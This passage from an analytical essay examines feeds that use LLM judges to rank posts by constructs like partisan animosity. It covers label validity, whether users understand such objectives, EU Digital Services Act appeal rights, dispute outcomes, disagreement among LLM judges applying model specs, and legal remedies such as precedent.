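The outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% intervals in brackets. Two degrees of warmth is a small change, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that it equals about three years' change in Americans' feelings about the opposing party. The effects on emotions had faded by the final survey. The intervals for warmth after the study come close to zero, but the two experiments had different participants, and warmth moved in opposite directions in them, as the researchers had predicted. It also seems unlikely that people were giving the answers they thought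 the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X.

In the mock feeds, downranking might have worked only because it replaced ranking by engagement. The experiment with extra posts helps address this possibility. The researchers left X's ranking in place and used the labels to choose extra posts to add. People became colder towards the other party, so the labelled posts had an effect even without a change to the platform's ranking.

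It's less clear which property of those posts mattered. They were all political, and no group received an equal number of extra low-scoring political posts or had low-scoring political posts moved down the feed, so people may have reacted partly to seeing more or less politics. A control group with the same change in the amount of political content would have separated these explanations.

### How the field experiment's labels were validated

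Piccardi and colleagues write that their classifier's accuracy matches the level of agreement between trained annotators, but the earlier feed study they cite doesn't quite support this. In that study, alpha for the total score was 0.90 between the two coders, 0.78 between the coders and GPT-4, and 0.76 between the coders and GPT-3.5, the model that the field experiment used. GPT-3.5 also agreed with the coders less than they agreed with each other on all eight variables.

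The task had changed too. The earlier test used Facebook posts from January 2023 and a three-point scale. The field experiment used posts from X and yes-or-no answers, and counted a post as AAPA if it expressed at least four variables. Its posts were also about a campaign that came after GPT-3.5's training data ended. An alpha for total scores doesn't show how often a cut-off leads to posts being misclassified. Suppose the model gets each yes-or-no answer wrong 10% of the time, independently. It would then wrongly count about 32% of posts that express three variables as AAPA, and miss about 24% of posts that express exactly four.

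The cut-off also affects what the label means. GPT-3.5 labelled about a third of the political posts that participants saw before the intervention as AAPA. Its answers tended to go together in groups, one containing support for undemocratic practices, violence and undemocratic candidates, and another containing partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts. A post with all four variables in the second group would reach the cut-off without supporting anything undemocratic. The most common answers also came from this group, so many AAPA posts may have been hostile to the other party without being anti-democratic in the ordinary sense. When *Science* published Piccardi and colleagues' study in 2025, the new title mentioned only partisan animosity, which seems a better description of what they had changed.

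### Feeds that let users choose among values

Later projects have moved from one construct to many. *Alexandria* (2025) presents a library of values for re-ranking social media feeds in real time. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) takes its values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory describes which basic human values support each other and which conflict. Its system estimates how far each post expresses each value, and users set weights for the values they want to see. In its simplest form, such a ranking gives post $p$ the score

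$$\text{score}_p = \sum_v w_v x_{pv}$$

where $x_{pv}$ is how strongly the post expresses value $v$ and $w_v$ is the user's weight for that value. In controlled experiments with 141 and 250 people, users managed to build feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these feeds differed substantially from the ones ranked by engagement.

Agreement on each value matters much more when users set the weights. The total for anti-democratic attitudes gave all eight variables equal weight, so a useless rating for undemocratic practices had little effect on it. But if a user could set the weights and cared only about undemocratic practices, the relevant alpha for a feed using GPT-4's ratings from 2023 would be −0.09, however well the totals agreed. A designer who offers a slider for each value therefore needs to measure agreement on each value separately, using a sample with enough posts that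 express it.

Confusing values with similar meanings, such as tradition and conformity in Schwartz's theory, could also distort the ranking. A user might give tradition a weight of 1 and conformity a weight of −1 because she likes old customs but dislikes pressure to fit in. Someone posts, "We still bake this bread every Easter, the way my grandmother did." The post scores 1 if the judge labels it as tradition, but if the judge mistakes tradition for conformity, it scores −1 and a post she wanted goes to the bottom of her feed. The same mistake would not change the score for a user who gave both values the same weight. Trained coders had the most trouble with categories that were easy to confuse, so agreement on pairs like this needs particular attention.

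Users themselves also have to judge whether a finished feed fits their values, because a check that reuses the labels behind the ranking would give a good result even if the labels were wrong.

### What an effect on readers proves

The experiment on X is good evidence that the labels carry useful information, because selecting posts by label changed how people felt. But labels can have that effect without measuring the construct they are named after. A judge that detected only anger could warm readers' feelings by demoting furious insults, yet it would not demote any calm proposal to ignore an election result.

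The case is strongest for partisan animosity. GPT-4 agreed well with the coders on it, and it was also the attitude that changed. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues also found that participants ended the study colder towards the other party if more of the posts they saw expressed partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation or biased evaluation of facts. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers didn't randomly vary each variable separately, and many posts expressed several at once.

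There is no such evidence for support for undemocratic practices, where the labels were poor and the attitude didn't change.

To find out whether the construct matters, researchers could compare three ways of demoting the same number of political posts. One group's feed would demote posts by the full score, another's by emotional language alone, and a third's at random. If the full score did better than random choice, the labels would have an effect beyond that of showing less politics. If it did no better than emotional language, there would be little reason to describe the objective as anti-democratic attitudes. Such a study would be expensive. Piccardi and colleagues planned for 600 people to detect a difference of 2 degrees between two groups, and detecting 1 degree would take about four times as many.

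## Whether affected people understand the objective

A feed can change how people feel about the other party without most of them noticing any difference, as in the experiment on X. But users have to understand a platform's stated objective to check whether the platform is pursuing it. If a platform announces that it will show less "partisan animosity", a user could understand four separate things about that objective.

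| What a user might understand | A question that would test it |
|---|---|
| The name | Is this setting about hostility between parties or about political content in general? |
| The definition | Does it cover contempt for a party's voters, or only for its politicians? |
| How the definition applies to a post | Does "My brother-in-law votes for them, which explains a lot" count? |
| What the system does with the score | Does the platform delete the post, move it down or put a warning on it? |

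People can know one of these without the others. A user might recite the definition and still be surprised that the system counts the remark about the brother-in-law. Another might predict the labels well but wrongly believe that the platform deletes the posts.

No published study seems to have given users a feed's definition of a construct like incivility or anti-democratic attitudes and tested whether they could apply it. The closest evidence concerns fairness rules, feeds whose objective people had to guess, and written principles for AI models.

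### Understanding a definition of fairness

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether lay people understood computer scientists' definitions of fairness for AI systems. They asked about the definitions and how to apply them to cases.

In the first survey, 147 people read a rule based on demographic parity, which requires each group's share of the awards to equal its share of the candidates. In one version, a teacher gives out lollipops for art projects. To answer one question, people had to work out that if 100 children with artist parents get 10 lollipops, the 200 children without artist parents must get 20. The rule stayed on the screen for all nine comprehension questions, and people got 6.2 right on average. Random guessing would give about 4, because seven of the questions had only two possible answers.

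The second survey gave each of 349 people one of four hiring rules. After Saha and colleagues dropped the questions that didn't fit with the rest, the average score was 53%. Guessing would give about 38% to 44%, depending on the rule. People did worst on a rule about the share of qualified candidates who are turned down, scoring 11 percentage points lower than on demographic parity. Those with a university degree scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school. Better explanations might have raised the scores, but the ones used already included worked examples and pictures.

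People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence correlated with their scores in the first survey (0.39) but not in the second. If a platform asks users whether its rules are clear, people who have misread them could therefore say yes.

Half of the people in the second survey said they had used their own ideas of the right decision, either alone or mixed with the rule. Saha and colleagues think these people failed to understand the rule, since those who did stick to it tended to like it less. That is plausible, but people who answered from their own ideas would lose marks whether or not they could have followed the rule.

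In the first survey, people who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers, against 5.5 for those who agreed with it. The second survey showed the same pattern, but the correlation was only −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores. People who understand a fairness rule may disagree with it because they see what it sacrifices. For example, demographic parity can stop a manager from hiring the ten best candidates. Saha and colleagues also raise the more worrying possibility that the people who understand a rule least are the least likely to protest against it.

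A similar test for incivility would need more care because, unlike questions about hiring rules, questions about incivility don't always have an exact right answer. If trained coders disagree about a post, a user who gives the "wrong" answer may understand the codebook as well as they do. The test should therefore use posts that coders agree on.

### Guessing an objective from the feed

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could apply an algorithm's objective without being told its name or definition. They showed 1,250 Americans political posts from X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants studied the ranking, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

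The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm's rankings well when its concept came to mind easily and formed a single idea, and when people applied that concept in much the same way as the algorithm did. Five algorithms met all three conditions, ranking posts by likes, date, severe toxicity, writing quality, or how much they were presented as factual. People predicted these rankings correctly 85% of the time and those of the other 20 algorithms only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They predicted a ranking by number of commas much less well than one by toxicity, even though commas are far simpler to score, because few people thought of commas.

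People could predict a ranking by severe toxicity from examples alone, which is encouraging for construct-based feeds. But the test pairs contrasted posts from near the top and the bottom of the ranking. Predicting where a borderline post will go is harder, and those are the posts people are likely to argue about. The word "severe" probably helped too, because lay people agree about slurs and threats much more than about milder rudeness.

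People did worse with "caring", predicting that ranking correctly no more than about 60% of the time. Caring is a familiar idea, but the model that scored it was moderately accurate. If a judge's labels are unreliable, users may be unable to see the objective in the feed even when they understand the word.

Some people also made correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Only 125 of the roughly 250 people who saw one of the five predictable rankings could describe its rule closely. Two people whose feed ranked posts by first-person pronouns scored almost perfectly by predicting that posts 15 to 17 days old would rank lower. A ranking by writing quality put pairs of posts in the same order as a ranking by non-toxicity 85% of the time. A user who thought that such a feed demoted toxic posts would therefore predict most pairs correctly, but could be wrong about a well-written insult. Like tests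 of LLM judges, a comprehension test needs posts on which the real rule and the likely misreadings give different answers.

Popowski and colleagues suggest that feeds built on societal values could be easier to understand than current ones. But one of their 25 rankings combined tradition, achievement, personal security and conformity to rules, and people predicted it correctly no more than about 60% of the time. The researchers had classed this ranking as neither a single idea nor a good match for people's own judgements, so it's unclear which problem mattered more. The total used in the feed for anti-democratic attitudes could also be hard to predict, because it adds up eight variables that users may not see as a single idea.

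### Knowing what the system does with a score

Some users don't know that feeds rank posts. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a study by Eslami and colleagues in which more than half of 40 participants were unaware that an algorithm curated Facebook's News Feed. It also cites a study in which 44% of surveyed YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence their recommendations. Awareness has probably grown since the Facebook study, but users who know that an algorithm exists may still not know what it does.

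People can misunderstand even a plainly worded control. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) describes a user who set trending posts to "high priority" and was puzzled to see a run of posts from accounts he followed. He expected the trending posts to come first, but the system mixed posts from different sources at random. He presumably knew what "trending" and "high priority" meant but misunderstood what the setting would do. Similarly, someone who sets "partisan animosity" to its lowest level may expect never to see any.

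Research on moderation rules provides more evidence about whether people like the rules than whether they understand them. Leibmann and Weld (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 communities. Members viewed their community's governance more favorably immediately after it added a rule, but the effect diminished after six months. Members could be pleased that a rule exists without having read it closely. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) reports that it is unclear how many people on Facebook and other large platforms read and understand the guidelines. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) thought that community rules were usually so vague that users interpreted them differently. That view fits the evidence on raters given short definitions, but it is one person's impression.

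Explaining individual recommendations may help less than hoped. Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) wanted short, non-technical explanations, but this preference about format doesn't show that they would understand them. *The Ranking Effect* reports that early work on explanations of Facebook's feed found limited benefits, partly because the explanations were too generic. Even a clear explanation can be false. *Alexandria* cites Mousavi and colleagues (2024), who showed that TikTok's explanations for its recommendations don't always match what the user did.

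### When users can see the intervention

Most of the mock feeds built by Jia, Hancock and colleagues had no sign that the researchers had scored the posts. In one feed, however, which 192 people saw, the researchers kept the ranking by engagement but blurred the high-scoring posts behind a content warning, and people had to click to read them.

Afterwards, everyone who had seen a feed rated four statements from 1 to 7, including that the platform threatened users' freedom of expression and that it tried to manipulate them. People who had seen the warnings gave higher ratings than those with any other feed. The gap was roughly one point, with Cohen's d ranging from 0.57 against the politically balanced feed to 0.77 against the feed in which the researchers had replaced high-scoring posts. The published figures imply an average of about 3.7 with the warnings, so people still leaned slightly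 towards disagreeing with the statements.

People could click to read a post blurred by a warning but couldn't read one the feed had replaced, so replacement restricted them more. Yet they objected more to the warnings, most likely because people can't object to a removal they don't know about. Jia, Hancock and colleagues conclude that replacing and downranking posts didn't raise concerns about free speech, but this holds only for people who hadn't been told about it. The finding doesn't justify ranking silently. Someone who would object to a rule if she knew about it has the same reasons to object when she doesn't, and silence only keeps the platform from hearing them.

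The experiment also can't show that knowing the objective caused people to object. The warnings came with blurring and an extra click, which might have annoyed people whatever the reason given. The researchers' description of the feed doesn't quote the warning, so it's unclear whether people saw the words "anti-democratic" or only a general caution. Researchers could separate these causes by telling half of the people with a downranked feed what it demotes and why, without blurring anything.

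The warnings seemed to reduce partisan animosity among Democrats but not among Republicans.

| Average partisan animosity | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement | 82.0 | 72.4 |
| Ranked by engagement, with warnings | 75.3 | 74.7 |
| High-scoring posts moved to the bottom | 76.7 | 68.0 |
| High-scoring posts replaced | 76.5 | 70.1 |

Animosity was 6.7 points lower with the warnings than with the engagement feed among Democrats, but 2.3 points higher among Republicans. Jia, Hancock and colleagues call this a backfire effect among conservatives, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the parties in the feeds' effect on animosity was far from significant (p = 0.40), and a rise of 2.3 points in groups of about 80 Republicans could easily be chance. The party difference in perceived threat came closer to significance (p = 0.06). This experiment doesn't establish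 that Republicans react worse to visible labels, though they may well do so, since earlier research found them more opposed to content moderation.

### Public votes on principles for AI models

Some AI developers train models on a written list of principles, which they call a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the thousands of judgements by crowd workers that other training methods use. This must be true in one sense, since people can read a list, but they may still not know how a model will apply the principles on it.

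In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic had about 1,000 members of the public propose statements about how an AI should behave and vote on each other's. The researchers turned the successful statements into principles for training a model. They dropped statements with low overall agreement, such as "AI should not give advice", and statements that divided groups of voters with different opinions, such as one putting the common good before individual rights.

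The votes show which sentences people endorsed, but not whether they understood them the same way. Two people might both vote for "AI should respect people's beliefs", one because she wants it to be polite to believers and the other because he thinks it should never contradict them. Their votes would count as consensus, even though the two would want opposite answers when a user asks whether the earth is 6,000 years old. Broad wording could make a statement more likely to be kept, because people who disagree about specific cases can each find their own view in it.

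*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, so their agreement may not reflect a settled view. The paper proposes testing this with pairs of equivalent statements, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". But these two aren't clearly equivalent. A model that refuses to answer deceives nobody, yet some people would say it isn't being honest. If support for the two statements differed, it could be because voters' opinions are unsettled or because they noticed a real difference in meaning.

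*Beyond Preferences* (2026) surveyed 101 people about two AI constitutions, asking whether they preferred or agreed with the principles and thought them appropriate. Asking people to apply the principles would be more informative, and the paper also suggests checking whether abstract endorsements predict concrete judgements. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes an AI court that would interpret principles through particular cases. Published rulings would expose the disagreement about the age of the earth and give people concrete examples to learn from, though the public might not read them.

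### Do familiar words help or mislead?

The argument for familiar words is that people can't use a concept that doesn't occur to them. Participants in Popowski and colleagues' study could predict a ranking by toxicity but not one by commas, though nobody had told them about either. A familiar name also helps people find what they want. In a study of *Alexandria*, people could express their wishes for a feed more precisely with its 78 named values than with a single, smaller set.

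But users who choose an objective by name may not understand it the way the system defines it. People call diets, workplaces and relationships toxic, so a user who hears that a feed demotes toxic posts might expect it to demote friendly tips for losing ten kilos in a fortnight. Perspective's definition covers comments likely to make people leave a discussion, so those tips would probably score close to zero. The user would then conclude that the system was broken, even though it was working as designed.

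People can also rely on familiar ideas instead of the evidence in front of them. In Popowski and colleagues' study, 44% of participants whose feeds ignored likes, views and other engagement thought that engagement affected the ranking. Many people in Saha and colleagues' surveys drew on their own ideas of a correct decision even with the rule on the screen. Neither study compared a familiar name with an unfamiliar one for the same rule, so they don't show how much confusion a new name would prevent.

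A platform could keep the familiar word and add the definition, but that may not be enough, since short definitions didn't raise agreement in the hate speech experiments. Users who glance at one line in a settings menu will probably also keep using their own meaning of the word. An example that contradicts the everyday meaning, such as "Friendly but dangerous diet advice does not count as toxic", might correct them better than a longer definition.

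## Whether affected people can contest how it is applied

Someone who understands an objective can still object to what a platform does with it. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended when it required real names. He could object that this was his real name. Under the same policy, a singer might argue that her "real" name is the stage name everyone knows her by, and a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband might argue that Facebook shouldn't require real names at all.

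People can raise the same three kinds of objection to a feed that demotes uncivil posts.

| What the person contests | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| The label | "I called the budget a joke, not the mayor, and your rule only covers insults to people." | Notice of the demotion, a reason, and someone who will read the post again |
| The codebook | "Mocking a politician isn't incivility, whatever your rule says." | The full rule, including the examples that raters see, and a body that can change it |
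| The construct | "People with good reason to be angry shouldn't lose their audience for being rude." | The objective, the evidence for it, and a body that can drop it or a feed that doesn't use it |

An appeal against a label works best when the codebook clearly settles the case. If trained coders would split evenly on how to label a post, a second reader only adds another opinion, and the post's author has a complaint about the codebook rather than the label.

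### What European law provides

Five articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, are relevant to these objections (Council of the European Union, 2022). How far they help depends on why a post ended up lower in the feed.

| Article | What the platform must do | Post demoted for breaking the platform's terms | Post ranked lower by the ordinary algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
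| 14 | Explain its restrictions and moderation tools in clear, unambiguous language | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| 17 | Tell the author what it did, on what facts and under which rule, and how to appeal | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not leave the outcome to software alone | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| 21 | Engage with an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
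| 27 | Disclose the main parameters of its ranking and any options for changing them | Applies | Applies |

Article 17 covers demotion as well as removal, but only when the platform acts because it considers the content illegal or incompatible with its terms. Articles 20 and 21 have the same limit. But platforms also demote posts that break no rule. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how they use classifiers to find content that is offensive or misleading enough to rank lower, but not enough to remove under their guidelines.

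A feed that demotes incivility could fall on either side of this line. If the terms promise less uncivil content, someone whose post is demoted can argue that the platform treated the post as incompatible with those terms. The platform can reply that the person broke no rule and that the civility score is a ranking signal, like a post's age. The ranking method may also matter. The first feed that Jia, Hancock and colleagues tested sorted posts by their total scores, so nobody decided to restrict any particular post. The later experiment on X moved a post down if it expressed at least four of the eight variables, which looks more like a decision that someone could appeal.

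If the platform's argument succeeds, the author can rely only on Article 27. She might learn from the disclosure that incivility is a factor in the feed, which is enough to contest the construct. But she wouldn't learn that her own post scored badly, so she couldn't contest the label.

### Rules that only the raters can see

Even a person who is given a reason for a decision may not be told the rule that raters actually used. One example is a January 2021 decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation. A Facebook user had posted a quotation, wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, about appealing to emotion instead of intellect. The user said the point was to compare this attitude with Donald Trump's presidency. Facebook removed the post under its policy on dangerous individuals and organizations.

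Facebook told the Board that it treated any quotation attributed to a person on its list of dangerous individuals as support for that person, unless the user made another intention explicit. The public rules didn't explain this. The Board overturned the removal, found the rules too unclear, and recommended that Facebook define terms such as "praise" and "support" and give examples.

Even if moderators had applied the unpublished rule with a kappa close to 1, the user would still have been arguing about a different rule, and a perfectly consistent second reader would have confirmed the removal. An LLM judge's prompt is the equivalent of this internal guidance. Publishing a one-line definition of incivility doesn't let people contest a label if the prompt also contains two pages of exclusions and examples.

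### How appeals turn out

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives more detailed figures. The Centre is a certified dispute body under Article 21, set up with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explains. It decides whether a platform followed its own policies, so it mainly hears objections to labels. Someone who objects to how a policy defines hate speech needs a different forum.

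| Outcome, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after reading the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after reading the content | 1,193 |
| Overturned by default, usually because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed. Users won 88% of the time if defaults are counted, but that figure is less relevant because a default shows only that the platform didn't cooperate. For hate speech, the Centre overturned 45% of decisions to remove content (35 of 77) and 70% of decisions to leave content up (1,006 of 1,433). For harassment and bullying, the figures were 43% and 37%, from much smaller numbers of cases.

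People choose which cases to submit, so these rates don't mean that platforms get most decisions about hate speech wrong. Three organizations that work against hate speech supplied nearly half of the reviewed cases about content left up, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. Another group submitted hundreds of racist comments posted around a football match. The Centre had reviewed 20 of them by the time of the report and disagreed with the platform on all 20.

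A simple calculation shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose that a share $e$ of a platform's decisions are wrong, that people appeal wrong decisions at rate $a_w$ and right ones at rate $a_r$, and that reviewers never make mistakes. The reversal rate is then

$$R = \frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}$$

If 5% of decisions are wrong and people appeal right and wrong decisions equally often, reviewers reverse 5% of the appealed decisions. If people appeal 10% of the wrong decisions but only 1% of the right ones, reviewers reverse 34% of the appealed decisions, although the platform is just as accurate.

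Reviewers make mistakes, and some reversals are just second opinions on borderline posts. A platform could also lower its reversal rate without improving anything, by asking staff to check the original model's verdict and explanation instead of reading the post afresh. Having independent raters relabel a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody appealed, would be a better way to measure consistency.

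There is even less evidence about demotion. The Centre began accepting disputes about demoted posts only in March 2026, the last month its report covers, and the report gives no separate results for them. People also can't appeal a demotion they haven't noticed, so a platform that demoted posts without telling users could report almost no reversals.

Winning a case may not help the post's author much either. The Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and by then few people would see a restored post in their feeds. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organizations' cases and knows of only a few that the platforms carried out.

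### Do appeals make people feel fairly treated?

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment to test whether different kinds of appeal improved people's experience of automated moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs led people to consider the system fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or to feel more in control.

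An appeal can correct a mistake without changing the user's opinion of the platform, so this result doesn't show that appeals are useless. The text of the appeals suggests one reason for the result. People contested the decision itself, but also the goal of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A second review of one post can only address the complaint about the decision. In later workshops run by Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, participants asked for representation, better communication and more compassion. Representation would give them a say over the codebook and the construct.

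Some appeal systems also seem to work badly in practice. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* studied people who had lost content or accounts on Instagram and TikTok, including activists, sex workers and sex educators, and found loopholes that left room for discrimination and fraud. Because these people had already lost content or accounts, the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

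### LLM judges interpret written rules differently

Platforms that use an LLM to label posts could use another to review appeals. This would be fair only if the two models interpreted the rules in much the same way.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently LLM judges apply the model spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full document and asked whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied. Claude flagged 48% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 36% and Gemini 37%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss's kappa for all three was 0.42. At those rates, replacing one judge with another would change 23% to 32% of the verdicts, even if no one had argued against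 them.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 judged the response compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude judged that omitting two well-established theories broke the spec's requirement of factual accuracy. The judges disagree about what the rule requires, and both readings are reasonable. A parent who appealed from one judge to the other would get a different verdict without learning which reading is correct.

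Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases and concluded that most reflected different interpretations rather than oversights. No judge was always the strictest. The researchers designed the requests to force a choice between two values, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently five smaller, publicly downloadable models judged whether responses complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude. The responses were to ordinary requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, the five judges were not unanimous on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous on more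 than 85%.

Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test. If each judge independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, any two would agree on 77% of conversations, but the full panel would be split on half. He and colleagues' results for the typical disputed rule are therefore roughly in line with Zhang and colleagues'. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may agree more.

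### Remedies borrowed from law

Courts have long had to apply vague rules to cases that nobody foresaw. He et al. tested two of the legal system's remedies. One is to tell judges how to interpret a rule, for example by following its literal wording or its purpose. The other is to rewrite the rule.

They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $p$ of the readings say that a response complies, its entropy is

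$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. For the five rules that divided the models most, giving every model the same interpretive instruction usually reduced disagreement, though for the rule about humanity's benefit only a few of the 12 instructions helped.

For the second remedy, one model rewrote a rule and another judged responses under the 12 instructions, as if it were 12 different readers. One rewrite changed "Your response must respect everyone's privacy" to "Your response must not infringe upon anyone's privacy" and kept the rule's list of other rights, including reputation and property. Average entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.345 to 0.096. Four other rules improved by similar or larger amounts. One dissenting reading out of 12 gives an entropy of 0.41, so disagreement was modest even before the rewrite.

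The change from "respect" to "not infringe" probably helps because most conversations have nothing to do with privacy. A banana bread recipe clearly doesn't infringe on anyone's privacy, but readers could disagree about whether it "respects" it. The new wording may also lose part of the original meaning. If a father asks whether to read his daughter's diary and the model neutrally lists reasons for and against, the response arguably doesn't infringe on her privacy, but it doesn't show much respect for it. Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, a stricter rule can unintentionally narrow a concept, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently applied rule may not match what its author wanted. The 12 readers were also a single model with different prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that different models would agree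 about the new wording.

A third legal remedy is precedent. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, replaced written rules with past decisions. Their method has three steps:

1. Software finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one.
2. A person or an LLM marks which of them are good precedents.
3. The decisions in those precedents determine the new decision.

They compared this with giving people or LLMs the existing written guidelines. In three Reddit communities, the task was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment. For two groups of crowd workers, it was to rate a post's toxicity from 1 to 5. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the one on record for that community or group.

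| Community or group | Gain from precedents, people (percentage points) | Gain from precedents, LLM (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, people who had seen toxic content but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, people who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus (Reddit) | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games (Reddit) | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole (Reddit) | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

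In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, people did no better than with written rules when they looked at the same past cases but made up their own minds. In AmItheAsshole, the pattern was reversed, and people improved by 20 points when they were free to depart from the precedents. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community tolerates ambiguous comments more than the others do.

The test favours precedents because the past cases and the "correct" answers came from the same source. A method that copies a community's earlier decisions will reproduce its later ones, along with its prejudices. If a crowd has often rated African American English as toxic, as some raters in Sap and colleagues' study did, binding precedents would repeat that judgement in new cases. A system of precedent therefore needs a way to overrule bad decisions, as courts have.

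When a user contests a label based on precedents, the platform can show her the cases that led to the decision, and she can explain how her post differs. That is probably easier than arguing about the meaning of "uncivil". The platform would first have to remove personal details from the cases, since they are other people's posts.

### Easier to contest, easier to evade

A precise rule is easier to contest because people can point to exactly what it covers. If a feed demotes posts that call a person by one of 200 listed insults, an author can show that her post contains none of them. But anyone who sees the list can also evade the rule by writing "id1ot" or using an insult that isn't on it. A rule against "hostility" is harder both to contest and to evade, because nobody can say exactly what it covers.

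He et al. describe the same trade-off in law, between rigid rules and broader standards that can cover unforeseen cases. They argue that vague standards are riskier when no institution exists to guard against misinterpretation. By that argument, a broad rule is less risky on a platform with a working appeals system than on one that demotes posts without notice.

How much evasion matters also depends on whether the rule describes what the designer wants less of or only a sign of it. If the aim is a politer tone, as in Rossini's definition of incivility, someone who drops insults to avoid demotion has done what the platform wanted. Publishing that rule in full does little harm, though some people will misspell insults to get past it. If the aim is less contempt for the other party, and insults are only a sign of it, the same person can still express contempt politely. The platform then has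 more reason to keep its list of signs private, but it should still publish the definition of contempt and some decided cases, and tell people specifically why their posts were demoted. Some people will use those reasons to evade the rule, but withholding them would leave everyone else unable to tell whether the platform had made a mistake.
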